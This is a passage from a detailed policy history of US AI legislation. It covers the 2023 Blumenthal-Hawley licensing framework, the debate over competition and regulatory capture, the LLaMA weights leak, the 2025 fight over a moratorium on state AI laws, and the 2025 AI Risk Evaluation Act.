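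The outline did not make clear what the license would require. Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes a duty to "register" with the oversight body. Registering means telling the government what a company is doing, while a license requires the government's approval. The framework used both words and did not say on what grounds the body could refuse. It also did not define "sophisticated". GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market in 2023, but in July 2024 Meta released a model of roughly similar ability for anyone to download. A law that set the threshold at GPT-4's ability would soon have covered many more developers than the senators had in mind.

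The second part dealt with legal accountability. The oversight body could act against companies whose models invaded privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm, and a private right of action would let injured people sue without waiting for a regulator. Congress would also make clear that Section 230 did not protect AI. The senators wanted to directly ban some harms that had already appeared, including sexual deepfakes of real people.

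The third part, "Defend National Security and International Competition", called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The framework had no part on competition between companies, although both senators behind it had sponsored antitrust bills less than two years earlier.

The transparency part would have required developers to disclose basic facts about their training data and their models' accuracy and limits. They would also have had to give independent researchers access to data, as Marcus had asked in May, and tell users when they were dealing with a machine. AI-generated deepfakes would have carried watermarks, and a public database would have recorded serious failures. The last part, on consumers and children, would have given people the right to human review of important decisions made by AI and control over the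 use of their personal data. It would also have set strict limits on generative AI aimed at children.

The senators had adopted much of what their witnesses wanted, including the licenses favored by Altman and Bengio and the testing before release favored by nearly every witness. They also included incident reports, an idea from Blumenthal's comparison with aviation. They left out Russell's compulsory recalls, Marcus's international agency and Bengio's advice to stop companies from publishing the weights of their largest models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

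Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the framework at the September 12 hearing. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that licensing was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" and compared it to a driver's license, because a company would have to pass a test before deploying a model. He said every existing agency would still have to learn to assess AI in its own field, since nobody would want to take drug approval away from the FDA. Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) reports that Smith also wanted to license the companies that rent out computing power for advanced models. Microsoft was one of the largest of those companies and OpenAI's main investor.

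William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the case for licensing frontier models. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction" because people would always decide how much power to give a program. He could accept stricter licensing in high-risk fields such as medicine, where regulators already had rules. He also argued that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI, so American restrictions would not stop developers abroad. Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true. Dally proposed keeping a human between the model and anything that could do grievous harm. This works only if developers do it, and the spread of AI agents since then has made the practice less common.

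Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought much of what Congress usually discussed was too weak. He called audits, transparency and ethical principles "half measures" because companies could turn them into paperwork while keeping a harmful business model. He wanted lawmakers to regulate how companies design AI systems, using the idea of defective design from product liability law, and to ban some uses outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. The framework mainly attached conditions to AI development, while Hartzog was raising the prior question of whether certain systems should exist at all.

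### The Warren and Graham commission

Graham had already taken his own licensing idea to Elizabeth Warren. On July 27, 2023, two days after the second hearing, they introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. It would have created a bipartisan commission to supervise online platforms, with an office to license the dominant ones. The commission could have revoked a company's license for repeated and serious lawbreaking.

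Warren and Graham's bill also included competition rules. Like the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, it would have stopped dominant platforms from favoring their own products. It would also have tightened control of their mergers. Other provisions covered privacy, children's safety and foreign ownership. The bill therefore covered most of the complaints the left and the right had made about Big Tech since 2017, and would have made one regulator responsible for all of these issues.

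Blumenthal and Hawley would have required a license for potentially dangerous models regardless of the company's size, while Warren and Graham would have based the requirement on size rather than risk. In 2023, the Warren and Graham license would have covered companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably too small to count as dominant platforms, even though they built some of the most capable models. Warren and Graham's commission would also have had no specific duty to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

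Nobody in the group introduced a bill that combined the two, with safety conditions for anyone who trained a powerful model and competition duties for the largest tech companies. Warren and Graham's bill never received a committee vote. It faced the same opposition as the 2022 antitrust bills and had fewer sponsors.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

The senators' own witnesses raised the main objection to licensing. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who favored a new agency, asked in May what could go wrong with one. Altman said it might burden small companies with costs that OpenAI could easily afford. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. He feared rules that looked strict but did nothing except "keep out the little players".

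Even without corruption, licensing could favor established companies in ways other than cost. An established company can keep selling its approved model while a newcomer spends money waiting for permission. The agency also needs experts, most of whom work for the leading companies or hope to, and those companies will help write the tests because they know the most about the models.

Antitrust thinkers had long made this argument about licenses in other trades. Tim Wu, a Columbia University law professor who had advised President Biden on competition, warned in 2023 that licensing tends to kill competition. Jeremy Howard, a programmer and teacher who supports open-source AI, argued in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict controls on model development would concentrate power in the few companies and governments allowed to have the technology, which he thought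 more dangerous than wide access.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, questioned whether licensing would improve safety. Their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argued that the cost of training a model of any given ability was falling, so a license would only delay dangerous models. They also saw concentration as a safety problem, because if thousands of products relied on two or three licensed models, a single flaw could affect them all at once.

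Critics of this kind saw Altman's enthusiasm as a warning sign, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and could only gain from a barrier to companies behind it. The suspicion is reasonable, but his testimony is weak evidence for it. He asked for a threshold high enough to exempt startups, researchers and most open-source projects, and said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. A company trying to shut out small rivals would be unlikely to exempt them, though the threshold would have protected OpenAI from a rival that was about to catch up. By May 2025 Altman had turned against licensing, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead.

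A size threshold is the best answer to the complaint about small companies. Bengio told the July hearing that training a leading model cost about $100 million. A company that can raise that much can also pay for auditors, so the direct cost of a license would probably not decide who competed at the frontier. Delay and official discretion are more serious problems for these companies, because a regulator that favored one applicant could decide which company led. The threshold also needs constant revision, because otherwise the law will begin to cover small companies if training gets cheaper. But if the regulator keeps raising the threshold, models as capable as those that first caused alarm will escape review.

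The framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules to protect the oversight body from capture. Such rules can stop officials from owning shares in a company or moving straight to a job there, but they do little to help an agency that lacks the knowledge to challenge what companies tell it. Blumenthal had raised that worry in May, when he said Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He also said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation.

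His other safeguard was private lawsuits. In July he told the witnesses that agencies often become captives of their industries and that lawsuits were a good check on them. An injured person's lawyer doesn't need the regulator's permission and has no reason to stay on good terms with the company. Hawley's distrust of agencies and Blumenthal's faith in them led to the same provision, which may explain how they could sign a plan centered on a licensing body only four months after Hawley had predicted that such a body would be captured. But a lawsuit usually follows an injury, so it can punish a captured agency's mistake without preventing it, which is too late if the mistake causes a catastrophe.

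The framework contained no separate competition duties like those in the Warren and Graham bill. Such duties would have dealt with the problem more directly by limiting how far a large licensed company could take advantage of its position. Blumenthal had said in May that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger" and that antitrust law was inadequate, but he and Hawley kept antitrust and AI in different bills. They may have wanted to avoid repeating the fight they had lost in 2022.

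Booker said he found the power of a few technology companies terrifying, and asked Altman whether it was dangerous for so few to build the leading models. Altman replied that it also had benefits, because the government would have fewer developers to watch. Few antimonopolists would accept that argument. A small number of developers is probably easier to supervise, but a regulator that depends on there being only a few has an interest in keeping the number small.

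### The leaked LLaMA model

The conflict between safety and competition was sharpest over open models. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone posted the weights online, where anyone could download them. On June 6 Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking how the company had assessed the risks before release. They complained that Meta's safeguards were minimal and that criminals could use the model for fraud, malware and harassment.

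In the letter's example, ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it. The comparison identified a real difference, since OpenAI could refuse requests on its own servers and Meta had lost any such control. It also made a closed product from a company tied to Microsoft look like the responsible choice. The two senators had spent years attacking technology companies for acting as gatekeepers, and were now criticizing Meta for failing to restrict access to its model.

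Amodei's safety argument, made in July, was that a company running a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, cut off abusers and change what the model will do. Once the weights are public, nobody can do this. He thought small and medium-sized open models were harmless enough and even the largest released so far posed limited risks, but he expected that to change within two or three years. Bengio, who had supported open-source software throughout his career, noted that a bad actor could adapt a published model cheaply, even if it had cost huge sums to train.

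Russell compared the publisher of a dangerous model to a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets, which would be responsible if a customer built a bomb, even if the package carried a warning label. The comparison assumes that the model is as dangerous as uranium, and nobody claimed that LLaMA was. Applied literally, it could make a university or an unpaid programmer liable for what strangers do with free software. Blumenthal himself called the issue complicated and said that open source could be an extraordinary resource.

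Antimonopolists had good reason to like open models. A startup that builds on downloaded weights doesn't need to pay OpenAI or Google, and neither company can cut it off or copy its product after studying how it uses their service. But LLaMA came from Meta, a tech giant that could afford to give away a model worth millions because it made its money from advertising, so Hawley could attack the release as another reckless decision by Big Tech. Blumenthal said in July that Meta's business interests seemed to be driving its agenda. He may well have been right, but smaller companies still benefited from the release.

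Under the framework, an open model as capable as GPT-4 would presumably have needed a license. Its developer would also have had to report incidents involving copies it could no longer monitor, and the senators never explained how this would work.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Hawley had proposed a simpler remedy at the May hearing. He said Congress could create a federal right of action letting anyone harmed by generative AI go to court with evidence of medical misinformation, election lies or other injuries. Marcus objected that this would make many lawyers wealthy and that litigation could take a decade. Hawley asked whether he really thought it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did.

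The bill that followed was much more modest. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on June 14, 2023. It would have added an exception to Section 230 for civil suits under federal or state law, and criminal charges under state law, against an online service that involved its use or provision of generative AI. The bill defined generative AI as an AI system that can generate new text, images, audio, video or other media from prompts or other data a person supplies.

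The exception would have removed a defense without creating a new right to sue. A teacher falsely accused of a crime by a chatbot, for example, would still have had to prove defamation under state law, including the level of fault that state requires. The bill would only have stopped the company from getting the case dismissed on the ground that the words came from somebody else. Hawley therefore overstated its effect in July, when he presented it as a guarantee that every American could defend their privacy, safety and interests in court.

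The bill might not have changed much for chatbots, because Section 230 probably didn't cover them anyway. Altman told Graham in May that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested during a Supreme Court argument that February that text composed by AI might fall outside the law. But no court had settled the question, as Marcus reminded Hawley, and a company's lawyers could still claim immunity even if its chief executive had disclaimed it. A clear rule would have spared injured people years of preliminary litigation.

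The exception was harder to apply to services that mix AI with material from their users. Suppose a person used a social network's own AI tool to polish a libelous post. A broad reading of the exception would have exposed the network to a suit, even though the libel was the user's and the AI had only improved the wording. As companies built generative AI into search engines, word processors and photo editors, the exception could have come to cover much of the internet. That would not have troubled Blumenthal, who said in May that he had favored abolishing Section 230 about fifteen years earlier.

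On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the Section 230 bill by unanimous consent. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill was too broad and would hold back American AI development. The committee had never marked it up. Cruz had backed the 2022 antitrust bill as a way to fight censorship, which the Section 230 bill did not address. He resented Big Tech, but he opposed exposing a new industry to liability when he wanted the country to lead it.

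### From the 2024 hearing to the end of the Congress

Blumenthal had hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but it did not appear, and he and Hawley introduced no bill in that Congress to create the licensing body. Schumer, whose support Blumenthal had praised, was separately holding closed meetings with executives, scientists and advocates. The first took place the day after the September hearing, and Hawley had pointedly thanked Smith for answering questions in public instead. In May 2024 Schumer's bipartisan group published a policy roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research and left most regulation to the committees. A bill to create a new agency had little chance of reaching the floor without Schumer's support as majority leader.

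Blumenthal and Hawley held another AI hearing on September 17, 2024, with testimony from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Most of the 2023 witnesses had been executives describing their own precautions or professors judging the companies from outside, while these four could describe how the precautions worked in practice.

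Saunders gave the most specific testimony, saying that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He thought that AI able to do most economically valuable work might arrive in as little as three years. Toner said that people inside the leading companies took that prospect far more seriously than outsiders realized. Saunders and Toner both wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers, which the 2023 framework had not mentioned. Harris told the senators that voluntary self-regulation was a myth and urged them to turn their framework into law.

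If Saunders was right that OpenAI could not reliably protect GPT-4 from its own staff, the company was a poor judge of whether GPT-4's successors were safe, and the case for outside inspection no longer depended on forecasts about future models. The criticism of LLaMA had partly relied on the idea that closed models are secure because their makers control them, and his account weakened that idea too.

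The Congress ended on January 3, 2025, without enacting any of the group's main AI bills. On the day of the September 2023 hearing, Hawley and Klobuchar had introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. It cleared the Rules Committee in 2024 but went no further. Blumenthal and Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. After Republicans won the Senate that November, Blumenthal lost his subcommittee chair and Cruz took over the Commerce Committee.

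## 2025: the fight to keep state AI laws

While Congress passed almost nothing on AI, the states began to regulate it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act barred companies from using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent, and Utah made businesses disclose when a customer was dealing with generative AI. In May 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing such laws, without putting any federal rules in their place.

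The idea of a moratorium on state AI laws came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon partly fund. He proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a May 2024 blog post, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The Associated Press article *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz raised the idea a year later at a Commerce Committee hearing, where Altman told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

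### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), barred states and local governments from enforcing any existing or new law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. An automated decision system could be any process that used statistical modeling or data analytics to produce a score or recommendation meant to influence a human decision. The ban might therefore have covered a state rule on the software that insurers use to set premiums, even if the software contained nothing most people would call AI.

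States could still have enforced laws that carried criminal penalties. The other main exception, for laws that made AI easier to deploy, had a drafting problem. One clause appeared to protect general laws that treated AI like any comparable product, but the text joined the conditions with "and". Read literally, a law qualified only if its main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, and few liability or consumer-protection laws would pass that test. A court might have decided that such laws did not regulate AI at all, but companies would have had good reason to litigate the question.

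The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted twelve days later that she had voted for it without knowing it contained the moratorium. She said she would vote no if the bill came back from the Senate unchanged.

Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass budget measures by a simple majority, with no filibuster, through a procedure called reconciliation. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of these bills, and the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on what qualifies. A plain ban on state AI laws would neither spend nor save federal money, so Cruz tied the ban to federal funding.

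### The broadband money

The Senate version, which the Commerce Committee released on June 5, added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for bringing internet service to places without it. A state that wanted a share of the new money had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

Cruz said the condition applied only to the $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it applied to the whole program. Cantwell's memo *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* used Utah as an example. The federal government had awarded Utah $317 million, but the state had not yet passed any of it to the companies that would build the networks. Under her reading, Utah could not distribute that money without certifying that it had stopped enforcing its AI laws, even if it wanted none of the new $500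 million.

In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a nonpartisan research group, read the text somewhat more narrowly. They concluded that the ban would directly bind only states that accepted new funds. But a state that took even a little, and later broke the ban by accident, could lose its entire BEAD award. They also thought private companies could probably sue to block a state's AI laws, so a lenient commerce secretary would not have protected states much.

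The parliamentarian's approval of the provision in late June came as a general surprise. She then reopened the question, and the next draft made clear that states refusing the new money would keep their old awards. This made the moratorium optional, but some states would have found it much harder to refuse than others. Obsolete noted that Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but Montana's award equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent. California and New York, which supporters often said the moratorium would restrain, could most easily have turned the money down. Rural, mostly Republican states would have been the most likely to accept the moratorium, which probably helps explain why so many Republican governors objected.

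### From the compromise to the vote

Hawley opposed the moratorium from early on. An advocate told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that Hawley was among the first lawmakers to say "we've gotta burn this proposal to the ground". In public he argued more mildly, on grounds of federalism, as one would expect from a former state attorney general. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the large technology companies, quotes him as saying he wanted states "to be able to try out different regimes".

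Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, four Republican votes would be enough to pass the change. In the last week of June, Hawley, Blackburn and Rand Paul, a libertarian from Kentucky, reportedly signed a letter asking Majority Leader John Thune to take it out, which left opponents of the moratorium one vote short.

Opposition from state officials was growing. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported the budget bill but could not accept a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected. Cantwell had worked for weeks to build this opposition. On June 18 she held an online event with Blackburn and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee, according to the Senate Commerce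 Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz to shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn agreed partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Her vote seemed to ensure that the ban would pass.

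Under the new text, an exempted law would survive only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. LawAI published an analysis that night arguing that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act, for example, burdens AI by design because it restricts what AI tools may do with a singer's voice. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday morning.

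Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, had reached the same view of the deal. He phoned Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and asked for the first hour of Bannon's *War Room* broadcast, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* in The Verge. They spent the day attacking what Davis called an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". By his count, 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. Davis also texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump made no public statement before the vote.

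At about 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that the provision was "not acceptable". Cantwell had already filed an amendment with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to remove the whole moratorium. She then filed the same amendment with Blackburn.

Accounts differ on who changed Blackburn's mind. Republican aides and technology lobbyists gave Bannon and Davis all the credit, and the chief lobbyist of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, largely agreed. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer gave much of the credit to LawAI and two advocacy groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The explanations are compatible. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language", which was LawAI's point, and several thousand angry calls would have made those problems harder to overlook.

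### Why 99 to 1 was not the real count

With Blackburn, Hawley and Paul against the moratorium, the Senate was split about 50 to 50, and a tie would not have removed it. Then Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, signed on to Blackburn's amendment. Cruz told a reporter that "the night is young", but a rumored 1 a.m. statement from Trump never came.

The vote took place after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the moratorium. The exception was Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill and had played little part in the dispute.

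Markey said the vote sent "a clear message" that Congress would not sell out children and communities for "Big Tech billionaires", as quoted in Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, said Republican leaders had wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party before final passage and to signal that the tally was not a real count. In the same post, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* (2025), he called the result "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents.

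Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but senators' known positions support him. Four Republicans had publicly opposed the moratorium by late evening, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also rebelled by Woolf's account, and at least two others had expressed concerns. If all senators had voted according to their views, the count against the moratorium might have been in the low or middle fifties. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank on the other side of the argument, also doubted that nearly every senator opposed preemption, and blamed the defeat on the contortions needed to fit the moratorium into a budget bill. About 45 Republicans had been ready to accept the ban on Monday morning, and there is little reason to think many of them had changed their minds about preemption by Tuesday.

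### The outside coalition

Several overlapping coalitions had campaigned against preemption since May. On May 19, Demand Progress, a progressive group that works on technology and corporate power, sent House leaders a letter from more than 140 organizations (*Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*, 2025). Two days later, Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children and technology, published a letter from 77 groups. Encode, an AI safety organization founded by young activists, helped lead that effort.

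The broadest letter came on June 30, when more than 130 organizations asked the Senate to reject the Blackburn-Cruz compromise. Its signatories included the American Economic Liberties Project and the Open Markets Institute, two of the main antimonopoly organizations in Washington. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy, a Christian group, also signed. They were joined by the AI safety groups Encode, ARI and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the NAACP and Gary Marcus, who in 2023 had urged the Senate to create an AI regulator.

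Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws had different reasons for opposing it. The antimonopoly groups objected to Congress favoring companies they already considered too powerful. Family-policy and child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and social media. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot maker over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". The West Coast dockworkers' union feared that states would lose the power to protect jobs from automation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a constitutional argument about the powers of state legislatures.

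The AI safety groups cared about all this to varying degrees, but they also wanted to keep states free to regulate the most powerful models, a goal they seldom mentioned. ARI's statement on the vote, MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, emphasized children's safety, artists and consumers. Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about catastrophic risk, noticed that almost nobody had openly raised that risk. He thought this was fair because people can use any valid objection to stop a bad bill, though they have to explain a good bill's purpose when trying to pass it.

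A few foundations paid for much of the organizing. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave ARI $3 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*. Encode's *Donate* page lists the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both concerned with extreme risks, among its donors. Encode also says there that it takes no corporate money. The Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up, funded Common Sense Media and Economic Security Project Action, another June 30 signatory. Adam Kovacevich, who runs an industry group, told Pluribus News that Omidyar's strategy was to invest in several nonprofits to create "kind of an echo chamber".

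He had a point about the letters, since shared funders make it easier to gather many signatories. But no foundation recruited the 17 Republican governors, and grants did not motivate Bannon's listeners. The industry also funded its own side. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, spent at least $1 million on advertisements for the moratorium. In August 2025 Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million to political committees that would oppose candidates skeptical of AI.

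The alliance became more organized after the vote. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel without telling them who else would be there. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and progressive organizers, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). In March they published a joint Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Future of Life Institute later announced a $550,000 grant to the Institute for Family Studies, a fellow member of the coalition, for work on AI and the family. The grant came too late to explain the family institute's signature in 2025.

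### The case for one national rule

The case for preemption is serious. AI companies sell the same model in every state, but state laws define even basic terms differently. Chilson counted 57 definitions of AI in state legislation. A company needs lawyers to work out which ones apply to it, and as with licensing, the cost is hardest on small firms. Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, said in Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) that startups would have to navigate "a chaotic patchwork of state laws".

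Developers also tend to build one product that meets the strictest rules. If California adopts those rules, its legislature ends up deciding what Texans can use, though they never elected it. Congress has power over interstate commerce largely to prevent this kind of problem. Supporters of the moratorium added that delay would help China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the provision would let companies build technology for the military and critical industries "without interference from anti-innovation politicians".

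Blackburn argued that until Congress passed national laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can't block states from standing in the gap" (*Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). She accepted preemption in principle, provided that Congress replaced the state laws with national ones. Cantwell also wanted a national framework. Hawley was more committed to federalism and saw value in states trying different rules. Unlike most of his peers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a position close to Blackburn's, writing that a moratorium with no federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds".

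The claim that state laws contradict one another is weaker than the claim that they are expensive. When Obsolete asked supporters for two state laws that a company could not obey at once, Chilson offered the 57 definitions but no such pair. Colorado's requirement that companies keep hiring data to prove they did not discriminate does not conflict with California's law letting people have their data deleted, because California makes an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep.

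The argument about China is harder to settle. China regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has still narrowed the gap, so regulation does not seem to prevent a country from competing. But China's main rules are national, so its example is little evidence about the burden of fifty different sets of state rules. A rule about AI in hiring can affect any employer, including small firms, while a law on frontier models can exempt small firms with a size threshold. The moratorium did not distinguish between these kinds of law. Congress could also have waited until a particular state law caused trouble and overridden only that law.

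### The defense bill and the executive order

Preemption returned in September, when Cruz included it in a legislative framework. In November, House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach it to the annual defense authorization, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. Demand Progress organized another letter, this time from more than 250 groups (*250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). UnHerd (2025) listed Hawley, Paul and Bannon among the opponents, along with governors as politically different as Gavin Newsom of California and Ron DeSantis of Florida.

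Preemption was harder to pass in the defense bill than in the budget bill. Opponents could filibuster the defense bill, so supporters of preemption needed Democratic votes, but they had no bipartisan text and their own party was divided. The negotiated bill released in early December contained no preemption.

On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose access to some leftover BEAD money. Trump told his advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress on a national framework that would override conflicting state laws. The recommendation was supposed to exempt certain state laws, including those on child safety, which suggests that the White House had taken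 Blackburn's objections into account.

An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. The task force can sue, but the state law stays in force unless a judge blocks it, and the government has to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. One likely argument is that the law unfairly burdens interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. The administration can put conditions on grants only as far as Congress has allowed, and the Senate had just refused to tie broadband money to AI laws.

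The order could still discourage state legislators, particularly in states that cannot afford years of litigation or the loss of a grant. Only Congress could give the industry the preemption of state laws it wanted, so preemption became a bargaining chip in the Senate talks and House bills of 2026.

### The laws that survived

Nearly 100 state AI laws remained in force after the July vote, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. They included the ELVIS Act and Utah's disclosure rules. Most of these laws have little to do with catastrophic risk, though two later state laws address it.

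Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. The California law requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a similar bill on the most powerful models, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and signed it in December, after Trump's order.

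The House version of the moratorium would have made both the California and New York laws unenforceable for a decade. The last Senate versions might not have, because the two states could have kept their laws by refusing the new broadband money. The July vote therefore probably protected the laws of states like Tennessee or Utah more than it protected the two laws that matter most to AI safety. Still, a five-year federal ban could have deterred legislators in other states, and a later Congress might have extended it to every state.

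Transformer called the outcome a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety, and guessed that a ban limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed. That seems right about Blackburn, who had accepted the compromise when she thought it protected children and musicians, but it is less clear about Hawley, who never accepted any version. Stopping the moratorium was still an achievement for safety, because in 2025 the states were the only American governments willing to impose binding rules on frontier developers. The rules they passed are modest. California's law requires a company to disclose how it tests a dangerous model, but gives the state no power to test the model or delay its release.

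## September 2025: the bill to test advanced AI before release

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, S. 2938, on the day Newsom signed California's SB 53. Their bill would let the Department of Energy test a frontier model itself before the developer released it, a power that SB 53 did not give the state. In a memo they shared with Axios, the senators contrasted their bill with proposals that "take a hands-off approach to AI". Cruz had published one such proposal earlier that month.

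The bill was more cautious than the framework the two senators had published in 2023, because it did not require licenses. The department would first test models and then use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules, which might include licensing. Blumenthal wanted an AI regulator, but Hawley expected the industry to capture any such agency. Gathering evidence before setting permanent rules probably made it easier for Hawley to sponsor a bill with him.

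### What developers would have to do

The bill covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). When the senators wrote it, a training run of that size would have cost roughly $140 million, at $2 per chip-hour. An Nvidia H100, then a common chip for training AI, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 percent of its peak speed, so 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which developers spread over tens of thousands of chips.

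A company that designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to take part in the department's testing program and hand over the materials the department requested for the tests. These could include the system's code, training data and weights, and detailed information about how the company built it, which together make up most of a frontier developer's trade secrets.

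A company that failed to meet either duty could not deploy the system. The bill defines deployment as selling the system, releasing it (including as open source) or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody. The fine for breaking the ban, or for refusing to take part in the program, would be at least $1 million a day.

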